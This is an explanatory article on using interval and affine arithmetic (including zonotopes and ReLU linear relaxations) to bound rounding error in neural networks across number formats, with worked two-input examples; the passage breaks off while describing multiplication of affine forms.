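# Interval and affine arithmetic for computing absolute and relative error bounds in neural networks

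## Rounding error in a trained network

Interval arithmetic and affine arithmetic are methods of calculating with ranges of values instead of single numbers, so that the final range always contains the true result. Numerical analysts use them to bound rounding errors. For a trained neural network, they give a guaranteed limit on how far the output a computer produces can be from the output the network's weights define in exact arithmetic.

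An error bound is most useful when the number format changes. Engineers usually train networks in 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32), or in a mixture of 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. Running the trained network in a smaller format saves memory, time and energy, but engineers then need to know how far the outputs can move and whether the network's answer can change. If a classifier rates a photograph as 51% cat and 49% dog, a very small shift is enough to change the label from cat to dog.

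For a long time, people usually chose a network's numerical precision by trial and error. In the talk *Towards Reliable Machine Learning*, Lauter and Volkova (2021) listed published work in which 16, 11, 9, 8, 4 and even 1 bit of precision had been enough. They asked why so few bits could suffice and answered, "We do not know. It just works." Their earlier paper, *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020), combines interval and affine arithmetic to calculate bounds on the rounding error instead of relying on trial and error.

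### What the network computes

A network is a chain of layers, and most of its arithmetic consists of weighted sums. In a dense layer, every output has the form

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are learned weights and b is a learned constant, the bias. Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, slide a small grid of weights across the input and form a weighted sum at each position.

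The network then applies an activation function to the sums. Without activation functions, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Softmax, usually the last step of a classifier, turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

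One of the networks that Lauter and Volkova analyse recognizes handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. It is small by current standards, with three dense layers, two ReLU layers, a softmax and about 0.7 million parameters. Even so, each unit in the first layer performs 784 multiplications and 784 additions, and the machine may round the result of each. Across the whole network, processing a single image can involve roughly 1.4 million roundings.

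### Floating-point numbers and the standard model

A binary floating-point number consists of a sign, a significand with a fixed number of bits k (the precision), and an exponent that sets the scale. With k = 8, the representable numbers between 1 and 2 are 2^−7 = 0.0078125 apart. The spacing doubles at 2 and at every higher power of two. Nicholas Higham's note *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic* (2020) lists 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as three consecutive numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format from Google with k = 8.

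The exact result of an operation usually falls between two neighbours, and the machine returns the nearer one. Between 2^j and 2^(j+1) the neighbours are 2^(j+1−k) apart, so the nearer one is at most half that distance away, which is 2^(j−k). The exact result is at least 2^j in size. Dividing the one by the other gives a relative error of at most 2^−k, whatever j is. Higham's textbook chapter *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002) states the consequence as the standard model of rounding:

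computed = exact × (1 + e), with |e| ≤ v = 2^−k.

The bound applies to a single addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or square root. The quantity v = 2^−k is the unit roundoff. Lauter and Volkova instead use u = 2^(1−k), the gap between 1 and the next larger floating-point number, and write the same bound as u/2. Many other papers use u for the unit roundoff, so formulas that look alike can differ by a factor of two. Keeping u for 2^(1−k) and v for 2^−k avoids the confusion.

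The values of k and the ranges below come from the survey *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023); u and v follow from k.

| Format | k | u = 2^(1−k) | v = 2^−k | Smallest normal number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 2.2 × 10^−16 | 1.1 × 10^−16 | 2.2 × 10^−308 | 1.8 × 10^308 |
| float32 | 24 | 1.2 × 10^−7 | 6.0 × 10^−8 | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
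| float16 | 11 | 9.8 × 10^−4 | 4.9 × 10^−4 | 6.1 × 10^−5 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7.8 × 10^−3 | 3.9 × 10^−3 | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 3.4 × 10^38 |

The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently. Bfloat16 has the exponent range of float32 and about three decimal digits of precision. Float16 has about four digits, but any result much above 65,504 overflows to infinity.

The standard model stops holding when a result overflows. It also fails when the result of a multiplication or division falls below the smallest normal number, where the absolute error still has a tiny bound but the relative error has none. Hardware can break the model too. IEEE-754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, requires correctly rounded results, but Boldo and colleagues judged in 2023 that specialized machine-learning cores were far from compliant, and that poor documentation made it very difficult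 to prove anything about them. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) lists common settings that invalidate a float32 proof, including TF32, a reduced-precision mode of Nvidia's matrix units, and automatic conversion to 16 bits.

A network chains a great many operations, and their errors combine. Two multiplications in a row already give the factor (1 + e₁)(1 + e₂). For a sum of n products, Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, use a classical result. Each product picks up at most n such factors, and n of them multiplied together differ from 1 by at most

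γₙ = nv / (1 − nv), provided that nv < 1.

The error of the whole sum is then at most γₙ times the sum of the sizes |wᵢxᵢ|. For the digit network's 784 inputs, γₙ is about 0.00005 in float32 and 0.62 in float16. In bfloat16, nv is about 3, so the condition nv < 1 fails and the formula gives no bound.

Real bfloat16 runs are usually less exposed to rounding error than that. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) notes that matrix routines commonly multiply 16-bit inputs but add the products in float32, so v takes its float32 value for the additions. Still, the arithmetic shows why a worst-case guarantee is hard to get in the formats where people most want one.

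Fixed-point numbers, an alternative for cheap hardware, are evenly spaced multiples of 2^−f, where f is the number of bits after the binary point. In the error model of *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026), rescaling after each multiplication introduces an absolute error of at most 2^−f, whatever the size of the result. Q16.16, for example, covers ±2^15 in steps of 2^−16, about 0.000015. Addition is exact as long as the result stays within range.

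### Absolute and relative error

The absolute error is the size of the difference between the computed value and the exact value. The relative error is the absolute error divided by the size of the exact value, and is undefined when the exact value is zero.

A rounding error can have a large absolute error and a small relative error, or the reverse. If a weighted sum is exactly 65,700 and the machine stores it in bfloat16, it rounds to 65,536, the nearest available number. The absolute error is 164, but the relative error is only 0.25%. In Q16.16, 0.000005 rounds to zero, which gives an absolute error of only 0.000005 but a relative error of 100%.

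Whether absolute or relative error matters more depends on the next step. If softmax assigns an unlikely class a probability of 0.00002 instead of 0.00001, the relative error is 100%, but the absolute error is too small to notice. For the leading classes, a relative error far below 1% can decide which class ranks first. Exact scores of 20.05 and 20.01 both round to 20 in bfloat16, where values near 20 are 0.125 apart, so the two classes tie.

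### The order of addition

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043. That is more than half the gap between 1 and the next bfloat16 number, so adding 1.0 gives 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives a sum that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then leaves it at 1. Both calculations round every operation correctly, and the exact answer, 1.0043, lies between the two results.

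In float32 these three numbers give the same result in both orders, but higher precision only makes such differences rarer and smaller. Lauter and Volkova's talk gives an example in float64: (1 + 10^17) − 10^17 evaluates to 0 because 1 + 10^17 rounds to 10^17.

Users rarely choose the order of addition on a graphics processor. Software libraries split large sums into blocks and add the blocks in parallel. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that the libraries choose the split according to the chip and the shape of the matrices. The number of requests a server handles together can also change the split. The effects can be large in language models, where one different word early on leads to a different text. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bfloat16 under 12 combinations of processor type, processor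 count and batch size, always picking the most probable next token. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, compared with zero in float32.

The same weights and input can give different outputs in different execution environments, meaning the hardware, software library, number format and order of operations with which the network runs. Anyone giving an error bound has to state which environments it covers. The float32 bound of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for instance, holds for every order of addition, as long as each operation follows the standard model.

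### Rounding, quantized weights and perturbed inputs

Moving a network to a cheaper format can change its output for three separate reasons, and the research on each is largely separate too.

Rounding error during execution is the difference between the computed and exact outputs of the same network on the same input. For example, multiplying a weight of 1.0078125 by an input of 1.0078125 in bfloat16 gives 1.015625, while the exact product is about 1.015686. Bfloat16 represents both the weight and the input exactly, so the error comes only from rounding the product.

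Quantizing the weights replaces the network with a slightly different one. Yuan and colleagues give the example of 1.00012, which becomes exactly 1 in both float16 and bfloat16. With an input of 3, the exact product drops from 3.00036 to 3. This change comes from converting the weight. Multiplying by the new weight involves no rounding, so the execution error is correctly computed as zero. The two effects can also be separated in practice. LayerCast, a system Yuan and colleagues built, stores weights in 16 bits but does all the arithmetic in float32, which removes most of the rounding during execution but leaves the weights quantized.

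Perturbing the input x replaces it with a nearby image or measurement and leaves the network unchanged. Converting the input data to a smaller number format is one example. Such perturbations are the subject of robustness verification, where the aim is to prove that no input within a given distance of x receives a different label.

If a user converts a network's weights and inputs to bfloat16 and compares the result with the old float32 output, the difference is at most the sum of four terms: the rounding error of the new run, the effect of converting the weights, the effect of converting the inputs, and the rounding error of the old run. A bound on the rounding error of the new run covers only the first term.

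Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, so a network with proven resistance to input changes may still be sensitive to rounding. Murray (2026) demonstrates this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* by adding a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, then adjusting the output biases to cancel it. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in float32 the huge intermediate values increase the rounding error by about six orders of magnitude.

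The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, against 98.40% before, and a formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images as robust. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the float32 network labels differently. The same search found no such case in three normally trained networks. The result shows that a certificate can fail to hold for the float32 network, but it is not evidence that ordinary networks fail this way.

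### Proved bounds and measured differences

There are two main ways to quantify rounding error. One is to derive a sound bound, which is a limit that the true error provably never exceeds for any input or execution covered by the bound's assumptions. The bound may be far larger than the true error.

The user can also measure the rounding error by running the network on test inputs in the lower-precision format, running it again in a higher precision, and recording the distance between the results. The high-precision result serves as the reference output. It has rounding errors too, but they are small because v is about 540 million times smaller for float64 than for float32. Beuzeville and colleagues test their formulas this way, using single precision for the computed values and double precision for the "exact" ones.

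Measured differences are usually much smaller than proved bounds. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) found that they were 100 to 1,000 times smaller for individual operations in transformers. They use both to check whether a remote server ran the agreed model. However, measurements cover only the inputs and execution environments tested. Murray uses float64 measurements, taken before deployment, to tighten a sound bound.

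Lauter and Volkova consider it completely intractable to derive a sound bound by hand for a million interacting errors. A program has to track the errors instead, and the simplest method is to keep a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network.

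## Interval arithmetic through the layers

Interval arithmetic represents a number by its lower and upper limits, written [p, q]. A known constant, such as a learned weight, is an interval of zero width. The method long predates its use on neural networks. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) traces it to work by Sunaga in 1958.

### The rules

Each operation has a rule that gives the limits of the result from the limits of the inputs:

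- [p, q] + [s, t] = [p + s, q + t]
- [p, q] − [s, t] = [p − t, q − s]
- [p, q] × [s, t] runs from the smallest to the largest of the products ps, pt, qs and qt
- f([p, q]) = [f(p), f(q)] for any function f that never decreases

Subtraction uses opposite ends, [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], because the smallest difference comes from the smallest first number and the largest second number. In multiplication, which product is smallest depends on the signs, so we compute all four products of the ends and take the smallest and largest. For [−1, 2] × [3, 4], the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8]. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the ends, so −2 × [3, 4] = [−8, −6].

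The rule for functions that never decrease covers ReLU, tanh and the exponential inside softmax. ReLU, for example, turns [−0.2, 0.6] into [0, 0.6]. The rule doesn't cover GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, because GELU falls before it rises. Its values at −2 and 0 are about −0.05 and 0, but it drops to about −0.17 in between. A program can split such a function at its turning point and bound each piece separately.

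If the inputs of an operation lie inside their intervals, the result lies inside the interval the rule gives. A program can therefore apply the rules one operation at a time through the whole network, and the final interval will contain every possible output.

### Outward rounding

That argument assumes exact endpoints, but the analysis program also rounds its results. Suppose it works in bfloat16 and adds 1 and 2^−9. The exact sum is 1.001953125. Rounding both endpoints to the nearest bfloat16 number gives the interval [1, 1], which does not contain the exact sum.

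Outward rounding fixes this by rounding lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up. It gives [1, 1.0078125], which contains the sum. IEEE-754 defines rounding modes for both directions. A program that can only round to nearest can instead move each rounded endpoint outward by one floating-point number.

Without this step, the result is no longer a proof, even in float32 or float64, which analysts usually use and where the extra width is tiny. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested a verification method called forward mode on an input interval of zero width. The right answer in that case is the network's margin at that input, which is the gap between the score of the correct class and that of a competing class. A valid lower bound cannot exceed the margin, but one of the bounds from forward mode did, by a small amount. The paper therefore withholds the robustness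 result for that setting, although its pre-registered rule would have allowed it. Plain interval bounds typically came within 10^−13 of the margin in the same kind of test.

Some analyses deliberately do not round outward. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, calculate the endpoints with the network's own rounding to nearest. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so these endpoints enclose every result the network can return. For the sum of 1 and 2^−9, the interval is [1, 1], which contains the computed result but not the exact sum. Their definition of a network also fixes the order of addition, from left to right. This method suits questions about what a particular implementation returns, but an error bound must also account for the exact value.

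### A dense layer in centre and radius form

In matrix form, a dense layer computes Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases. Applying the rules to every product and sum works, but there is a shorter way. Write each input interval as a centre c, its midpoint, and a radius r, half its width. Then

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. An input that moves by up to r moves the weighted sum by up to |w|r, and in the worst case all these movements push in the same direction, so their sizes add up. The bias shifts the interval without widening it.

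*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used this form to train image classifiers with provable resistance to small input changes. The form is still standard, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) repeats the equations and describes them as the core of all recent leading methods for such training. For activation functions, the program switches back to lower and upper limits and applies the function to each.

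A network with two inputs is small enough to work by hand:

- x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6]
- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The input centres are 1 and 0.5, and both radii are 0.1. In the first layer the centres become 1.5 and 0.5, and both radii become 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the sum lies in [1.3, 1.7] and the difference in [0.3, 0.7]. Both intervals are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output has centre 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and radius 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so interval arithmetic gives [0.6, 1.4] for y.

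### The dependency problem

The true range of y is half as wide. Neither ReLU changes its input here, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

To reach 0.6, the network would need h₁ = 1.3 and h₂ = 0.7 at the same time. But h₁ is 1.3 only when x₁ is 0.9, and h₂ is 0.7 only when x₁ is 1.1. The interval rules allow this impossible combination because they let h₁ and h₂ vary independently within their intervals. This unnecessary widening of the bound, caused by ignoring that two quantities vary together, is called the dependency problem or, in some papers, the decorrelation effect.

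Working layer by layer gives extra width because it takes the absolute values of the weights before multiplying the matrices. For two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves that the true output radius is |W₂W₁|r, while working layer by layer gives |W₂||W₁|r. In the example, W₂W₁ is (0, 2) because the two contributions of x₁ cancel, so the true radius is 0.2. Taking absolute values first gives (2, 2), and so a radius of 0.4 around the same centre.

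The width therefore depends on how the network computes its function, not only on the function itself. A network that computed y = 2x₂ directly would get the exact range [0.8, 1.2]. More generally, Hwang and colleagues prove that for any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, rounded to floating-point values, there is a floating-point network whose interval analysis returns the exact minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. The theorem does not guarantee that an ordinary trained network has this property.

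Sometimes a program can get tighter bounds by merging linear steps before applying the interval rules. Gowal and colleagues do this at the end of a classifier, where only the difference between two scores matters. Suppose the scores in the example were h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. Their intervals are [1.6, 2.4] and [0.6, 1.4], and subtracting the second from the first gives [0.2, 1.8]. Subtracting the formulas first leaves 2h₂, whose interval is [0.6, 1.4].

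Merging does not work across a ReLU that may be on or off, so some of the loss remains in most networks. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) shows that this loss can grow exponentially with depth. In the example, affine arithmetic instead keeps x₁ as a shared term, which cancels in the last step.

### A range is not an error

The interval [0.6, 1.4] describes how far y moves when the inputs move, in exact arithmetic. By itself it says nothing about rounding.

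Rounding can cause an error even when the input is known exactly. For example, bfloat16 represents x₁ = 1.0078125 and x₂ = 0.50390625 exactly. The exact output for this fixed input is 2x₂ = 1.0078125, so the range has zero width. A machine that does every step in bfloat16 rounds x₁ + x₂ from 1.51171875 up to 1.515625 but computes x₁ − x₂ exactly. Subtracting the second result from the first gives 1.01171875, which rounds up to 1.015625, an error of 0.0078125.

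The values inside a network can also vary widely from input to input without causing any rounding error. This happens in one of the small networks studied by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who had a language model write the weights from a plain-language specification. The network checks the Luhn checksum used on payment cards and takes any of the 10^16 strings of 16 digits as input. Its weights are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms in any weighted sum add up to at most 44,405. Float32 represents every whole number up to 2^24, about 16.8 million, so every partial sum is exact regardless of the order of addition.

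Interval arithmetic can bound rounding error directly for a single input if the analysis uses the same number format as the network and rounds outward. The interval then contains both the exact and the computed output, so the error is at most its width. For the input above, the interval is [1, 1.015625], and its width of 0.015625 is twice the true error. This doesn't work for a box of inputs, because the width then reflects variation in the inputs as well as rounding. Lauter and Volkova therefore keep separate terms for the rounding error and use interval arithmetic to bound how much each operation can enlarge them.

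For some engineering decisions the range is enough. Umuroglu, Berganski and colleagues (2025), in *SIRA*, use interval arithmetic to design circuits for neural networks on FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture. The networks use small integers for weights and activations. Integer addition is exact as long as the accumulator, the register that holds the running sum, has enough bits. If the sum lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit H, the number of bits needed is

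⌈log₂ max(|L|, |H| + 1)⌉ + 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Suppose the weights are 3, −2 and 1 and each input is a whole number from 0 to 15. The sum then lies between −30 and 60, and 7 bits are enough. The more common method looks only at the number formats. It has to allow for any 4-bit weights, and asks for 10 bits.

Across four image classifiers, the accumulators from Umuroglu and colleagues were on average 22% narrower than those from the format-based method and 63% narrower than the usual 32 bits. Narrower accumulators alone saved only about 3% of the chips' basic logic cells, so most of the savings in their designs came from another optimization. The values they recorded on test images all fell inside the computed ranges, which were sometimes wider than the observed ones. Some ranges had zero width. In one layer, for example, ten channels produced the same number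 for every image. A designer can remove such channels without affecting accuracy.

### The error recursion

For floating-point networks, the analysis needs a bound on each unit's rounding error as well as its range. Let h be the exact outputs of the previous layer and ĥ the outputs that the machine computed. Suppose an earlier step has shown that |ĥ − h| ≤ ε entrywise, where the vector ε has one entry per unit. The next layer should compute Wh + b, but the machine's result is off because it starts from ĥ instead of h and because it rounds along the way.

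One source of error in a layer's output is the error in its input. Suppose the computed input ĥ differs from the exact input h by at most ε in each component, where ε is a vector of bounds. Even with perfect arithmetic, the layer would compute Wĥ + b, which differs from Wh + b by at most |W|ε in each component.

The other is fresh rounding. The bound for sums of products from the previous section limits it to γₙ(|W||ĥ| + |b|), with γₙ = nv/(1 − nv) and nv < 1. Here n is the number of inputs plus one, since the bias is one more term in the sum. The machine's values ĥ are at most |h| + ε in size, so the new error bound is

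ε′ = |W|ε + γₙ(|W|(|h| + ε) + |b|).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this for float32 in their Lemma 1. It holds for every order of addition and for machines that combine a multiplication and an addition into one rounded step. The same derivation works in any other format with that format's v, if nothing overflows or underflows.

ReLU adds no error, because it returns either its input or an exact zero. It also never moves two numbers further apart, so the error bound on its input also holds for its output. If a unit's exact input plus the error bound is at most zero, the computed output is exactly zero, and the unit need not count toward n in the next layer.

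Suppose again that the two-input network runs every operation in bfloat16, where v = 1/256, and that its inputs are exact, so ε starts at zero. Each unit has two inputs and a bias of zero, so n = 3 and γ₃ = 3/253, about 0.0119. The formula contains |h|, the exact size of each input, which varies over the box. Replacing it with the largest size its interval allows keeps the bound valid. In the first layer these sizes are 1.1 and 0.6, so the error bound for each unit is 0.0119 × 1.7, or about 0.0202.

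The first layer's errors contribute 0.0202 + 0.0202, about 0.0403, to the second layer's error bound. New rounding adds at most 0.0119 × (1.7 + 0.7 + 0.0403), about 0.0289, for a total of 0.0693.

| Quantity | Range from intervals | Error bound in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | [1.3, 1.7] | 0.0202 |
| h₂ | [0.3, 0.7] | 0.0202 |
| y | [0.6, 1.4] | 0.0693 |

In float32 the same calculation gives about 0.000001 for y.

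The bfloat16 bound is nearly nine times the error of 0.0078 at the input worked out earlier. One reason is that γ₃ allows for three roundings per term, while only one operation per unit can round here, because multiplying by 1 or −1 and adding a zero bias are exact. With n = 1, the bound for y falls to 0.023.

The inherited error doubled in the last step because y depends on two units, each with a weight of size 1. An operation's amplification factor is the number by which it multiplies the error already in its inputs. These factors multiply across layers, and *LAMP* (2026) notes that worst-case rounding bounds for deep networks grow exponentially with depth.

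The recursion can still give useful guarantees for small networks. One network from Bhattacharjee and colleagues converts Roman numerals to ordinary numbers. Its last layer uses weights such as 0.01, which have no exact binary form. They evaluated the bound for all 3,999 numerals and found a total error of at most 0.0088. An error below 0.5 cannot change the rounded answer, so the network converts every numeral correctly in float32.

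Another network computes US income tax for incomes up to $2 million. In exact arithmetic it stays within about 2 cents of the official schedule. The recursion bounds the rounding error by $1.88, which proves a total error of at most $1.90 for every income and every order of addition. In a float32 run over all whole-dollar incomes, the largest deviation was $0.18. Most of the lost precision comes from a bias of −30 that another term of +30 cancels. The fresh-rounding term adds up magnitudes before any cancellation, so it counts both. For networks of this kind, counting all 32 hidden units gave bounds of up to $19.70, while leaving out the units that cannot switch on gave bounds of at most $2.63.

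The recursion gives every unit its own bound. Murray uses a single number per layer, the length of the error vector, which is more compact but doesn't show which units are sensitive. For this reason, El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025) work unit by unit in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*. They show that the relative error of a weighted sum is proportional to its condition number, |W||h| divided by |Wh|. For y = h₁ − h₂, the condition number is 2 when h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0.5. It rises to 29 when h₂ is 1.4, because the terms nearly cancel.

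Their program first runs a layer in low precision, estimates the ratio for each unit (together with a similar factor for the activation function), and recomputes only the sensitive units in higher precision. On small image classifiers, this was often much more accurate than using low precision throughout, and it took far fewer computing resources than using high precision throughout. Because the ratios are estimates, the method helps choose the precision but does not give a proven error bound.

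### Cost

Tracking ranges in centre and radius form takes about as much computation as running the network twice, because each layer needs one multiplication by W and one by |W|, and these products dominate the work. Tracking lower and upper limits takes about as much as four runs. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) gives the same two figures, assuming the program computes |W|, or the positive and negative parts of W, in advance.

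The error recursion adds only one multiplication by |W| per layer, because its terms can be regrouped as |W|(ε + γₙ(|h| + ε)) + γₙ|b|. Computing a range and an error bound for a box of inputs therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, plus whatever outward rounding adds.

Because interval bounds take so little computation, Gowal and colleagues could compute them at every training step. This training changed the networks so that the bounds became fairly tight, which does not happen in ordinary training. Methods that describe each unit by linear functions of the inputs track how units depend on the same inputs, and they usually give tighter bounds on ordinarily trained networks. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, the computation these methods need grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which is 784 for a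 small image of a digit.

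## Affine arithmetic through the layers

Affine arithmetic stores each number as a formula that records which sources of uncertainty it depends on. If two numbers depend on the same source, its effects can cancel when the program combines the numbers. Comba and Stolfi introduced the method in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics* (1993) to draw curved surfaces, because long chains of interval operations gave ranges too wide to use.

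### Affine forms

An affine form is a centre value plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

x = c + a₁ε₁ + a₂ε₂ + … + aₘεₘ.

Each noise symbol ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1 that represents one source of uncertainty. The absolute value of its coefficient is the most that source can change x. The range of the form is [c − r, c + r], where the radius r is |a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₘ|. An interval with centre c and radius r becomes the form c + rε, where ε is a new symbol.

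A symbol has the same value in every form where it occurs. To add two forms, the program adds their centres and the matching coefficients of each symbol. To multiply a form by a weight, it multiplies the centre and every coefficient by that weight. A dense layer needs only these two operations, so affine arithmetic computes its weighted sums exactly.

In the two-input network from the previous section, the inputs are x₁ = 1 + 0.1ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.1ε₂. Then

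- x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 + 0.1ε₁ + 0.1ε₂, with range [1.3, 1.7]
- x₁ − x₂ = 0.5 + 0.1ε₁ − 0.1ε₂, with range [0.3, 0.7]

Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves the forms unchanged, and they are also the forms for h₁ and h₂. Subtracting them gives y = 1 + 0.2ε₂. The symbol for x₁ cancels, which leaves the true range, [0.8, 1.2]. Interval arithmetic gave [0.6, 1.4] from the same ranges for h₁ and h₂.

The difference between interval and affine arithmetic grows with depth. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* analyses layers that only apply a random rotation to their n inputs. In interval arithmetic, each layer multiplies the interval widths by about √(2n/π), while affine arithmetic stays exact. With 100 units per layer, the factor is about 8. The first layer's intervals are exact, but the next two layers make them about 64 times too wide.

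### Zonotopes

The forms for h₁ and h₂ also show which values can occur together. Setting ε₁ and ε₂ to −1 or 1 in every combination gives the points (1.7, 0.5), (1.5, 0.7), (1.5, 0.3) and (1.3, 0.5). These are the corners of a diamond that contains every possible pair (h₁, h₂). The intervals describe a square with twice the area. One of its corners is (1.3, 0.7), the impossible pair that made the interval bound too wide.

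The diamond is a simple zonotope, the set of points described by several affine forms that share noise symbols. *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* (Stolfi and de Figueiredo, 2003) shows that a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre and that in two dimensions n noise symbols give it up to 2n sides.

Research on network verification mostly uses the geometric name, zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) writes a zonotope as a vector c of centres and a matrix G, each row of which holds the coefficients of one affine form. A dense layer with weights W and biases b turns c into Wc + b and G into WG. According to *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026), Gehr and colleagues used zonotopes in 2018 in AI², a program that proves safety and robustness properties of convolutional networks.

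### ReLU and other nonlinear functions

For a ReLU with input range [L, U], the program passes the affine form on unchanged if L ≥ 0 and replaces it with zero if U ≤ 0. If L < 0 < U, the ReLU is unstable and no affine form describes its output exactly. Comba and Stolfi handle any nonlinear function by replacing it with a line and adding a new noise symbol, whose coefficient is the largest gap between the line and the function.

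To find the best line for an unstable ReLU, consider a slope s between 0 and 1. The difference ReLU(x) − sx is zero at x = 0, −sL at the left end of the range and (1 − s)U at the right end. It is never negative, so it lies between 0 and the larger of the two end values. Increasing s raises the left value and lowers the right one. The larger value is therefore smallest when the two are equal, which gives

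s = U / (U − L).

The difference then runs from 0 to −UL/(U − L). Let m be half of that maximum:

m = −UL / (2(U − L)).

ReLU stays within m of the line sx + m, so the output form is

sx + m + m·ε_new,

where x is the whole input form. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, use this rule and describe it as standard.

We can make one ReLU in the example unstable by moving x₂ to [0.8, 1.0], so that x₂ = 0.9 + 0.1ε₂. The sum x₁ + x₂ is still positive, and h₁ = 1.9 + 0.1ε₁ + 0.1ε₂. The difference x₁ − x₂ = 0.1 + 0.1ε₁ − 0.1ε₂ now has the range [−0.1, 0.3]. With L = −0.1 and U = 0.3, the slope is 0.75 and m is 0.0375. This gives

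- h₂ = 0.1125 + 0.075ε₁ − 0.075ε₂ + 0.0375ε₃
- y = h₁ − h₂ = 1.7875 + 0.025ε₁ + 0.175ε₂ − 0.0375ε₃

| | Range of y | Width |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [1.6, 2.0] | 0.4 |
| Affine arithmetic | [1.55, 2.025] | 0.475 |
| Interval arithmetic | [1.4, 2.1] | 0.7 |

The true range follows from y = min(x₁ + x₂, 2x₂). In the affine result, ε₁ no longer cancels completely because h₂ contains only three quarters of it.

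For h₂ alone, the affine range of [−0.075, 0.3] is worse than the correct range of [0, 0.3] from interval arithmetic, because it includes negative numbers, which a ReLU never returns. Debbas and colleagues also test constrained zonotopes, which add the conditions that a ReLU's output is at least zero and at least as large as its input. In the example, these conditions reduce the upper limit of y from 2.025 to the true value of 2.0 and leave the lower limit at 1.55. With constrained zonotopes, the program has to solve an optimization problem for each end of each output range.

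Other slopes also give valid bounds. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* recommends a setting that gives a slope of (U/(U − L))², or 0.5625 here. The new term then grows from 0.0375 to about 0.066, and the range of y widens to about [1.51, 2.04].

Smooth functions such as tanh work the same way. Stolfi and de Figueiredo give the example of the square root for inputs between 0.25 and 1.75. One line they try, 0.5x + 0.4, has an error term of 0.15. The best line, about 0.549x + 0.409, has an error term of 0.047.

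For smooth functions, halving the input range reduces the new term to about a quarter. For an unstable ReLU, halving both L and U only halves m. If narrowing the range puts it entirely on one side of zero, however, the new term disappears.

*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* approximates the whole softmax function by its tangent at the centre and uses second derivatives to bound the error. To bound those derivatives, it subtracts the scores' affine forms from each other before applying the exponential, so that shared symbols cancel.

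### Multiplying two affine forms

The layers so far multiply uncertain values only by fixed weights. When both factors are uncertain, the product contains terms such as ε₁ε₂, which an affine form cannot hold. Let x have centre x₀ and coefficients xᵢ, and let y have centre y₀ and coefficients yᵢ. Comba and Stolfi's rule for the product is

xy = x₀y₀ + Σ(x₀yᵢ + y₀xᵢ)εᵢ + rₓrᵧ·ε_new,

where rₓ and rᵧ are the radii of the two forms. The last term covers all the products of symbols.

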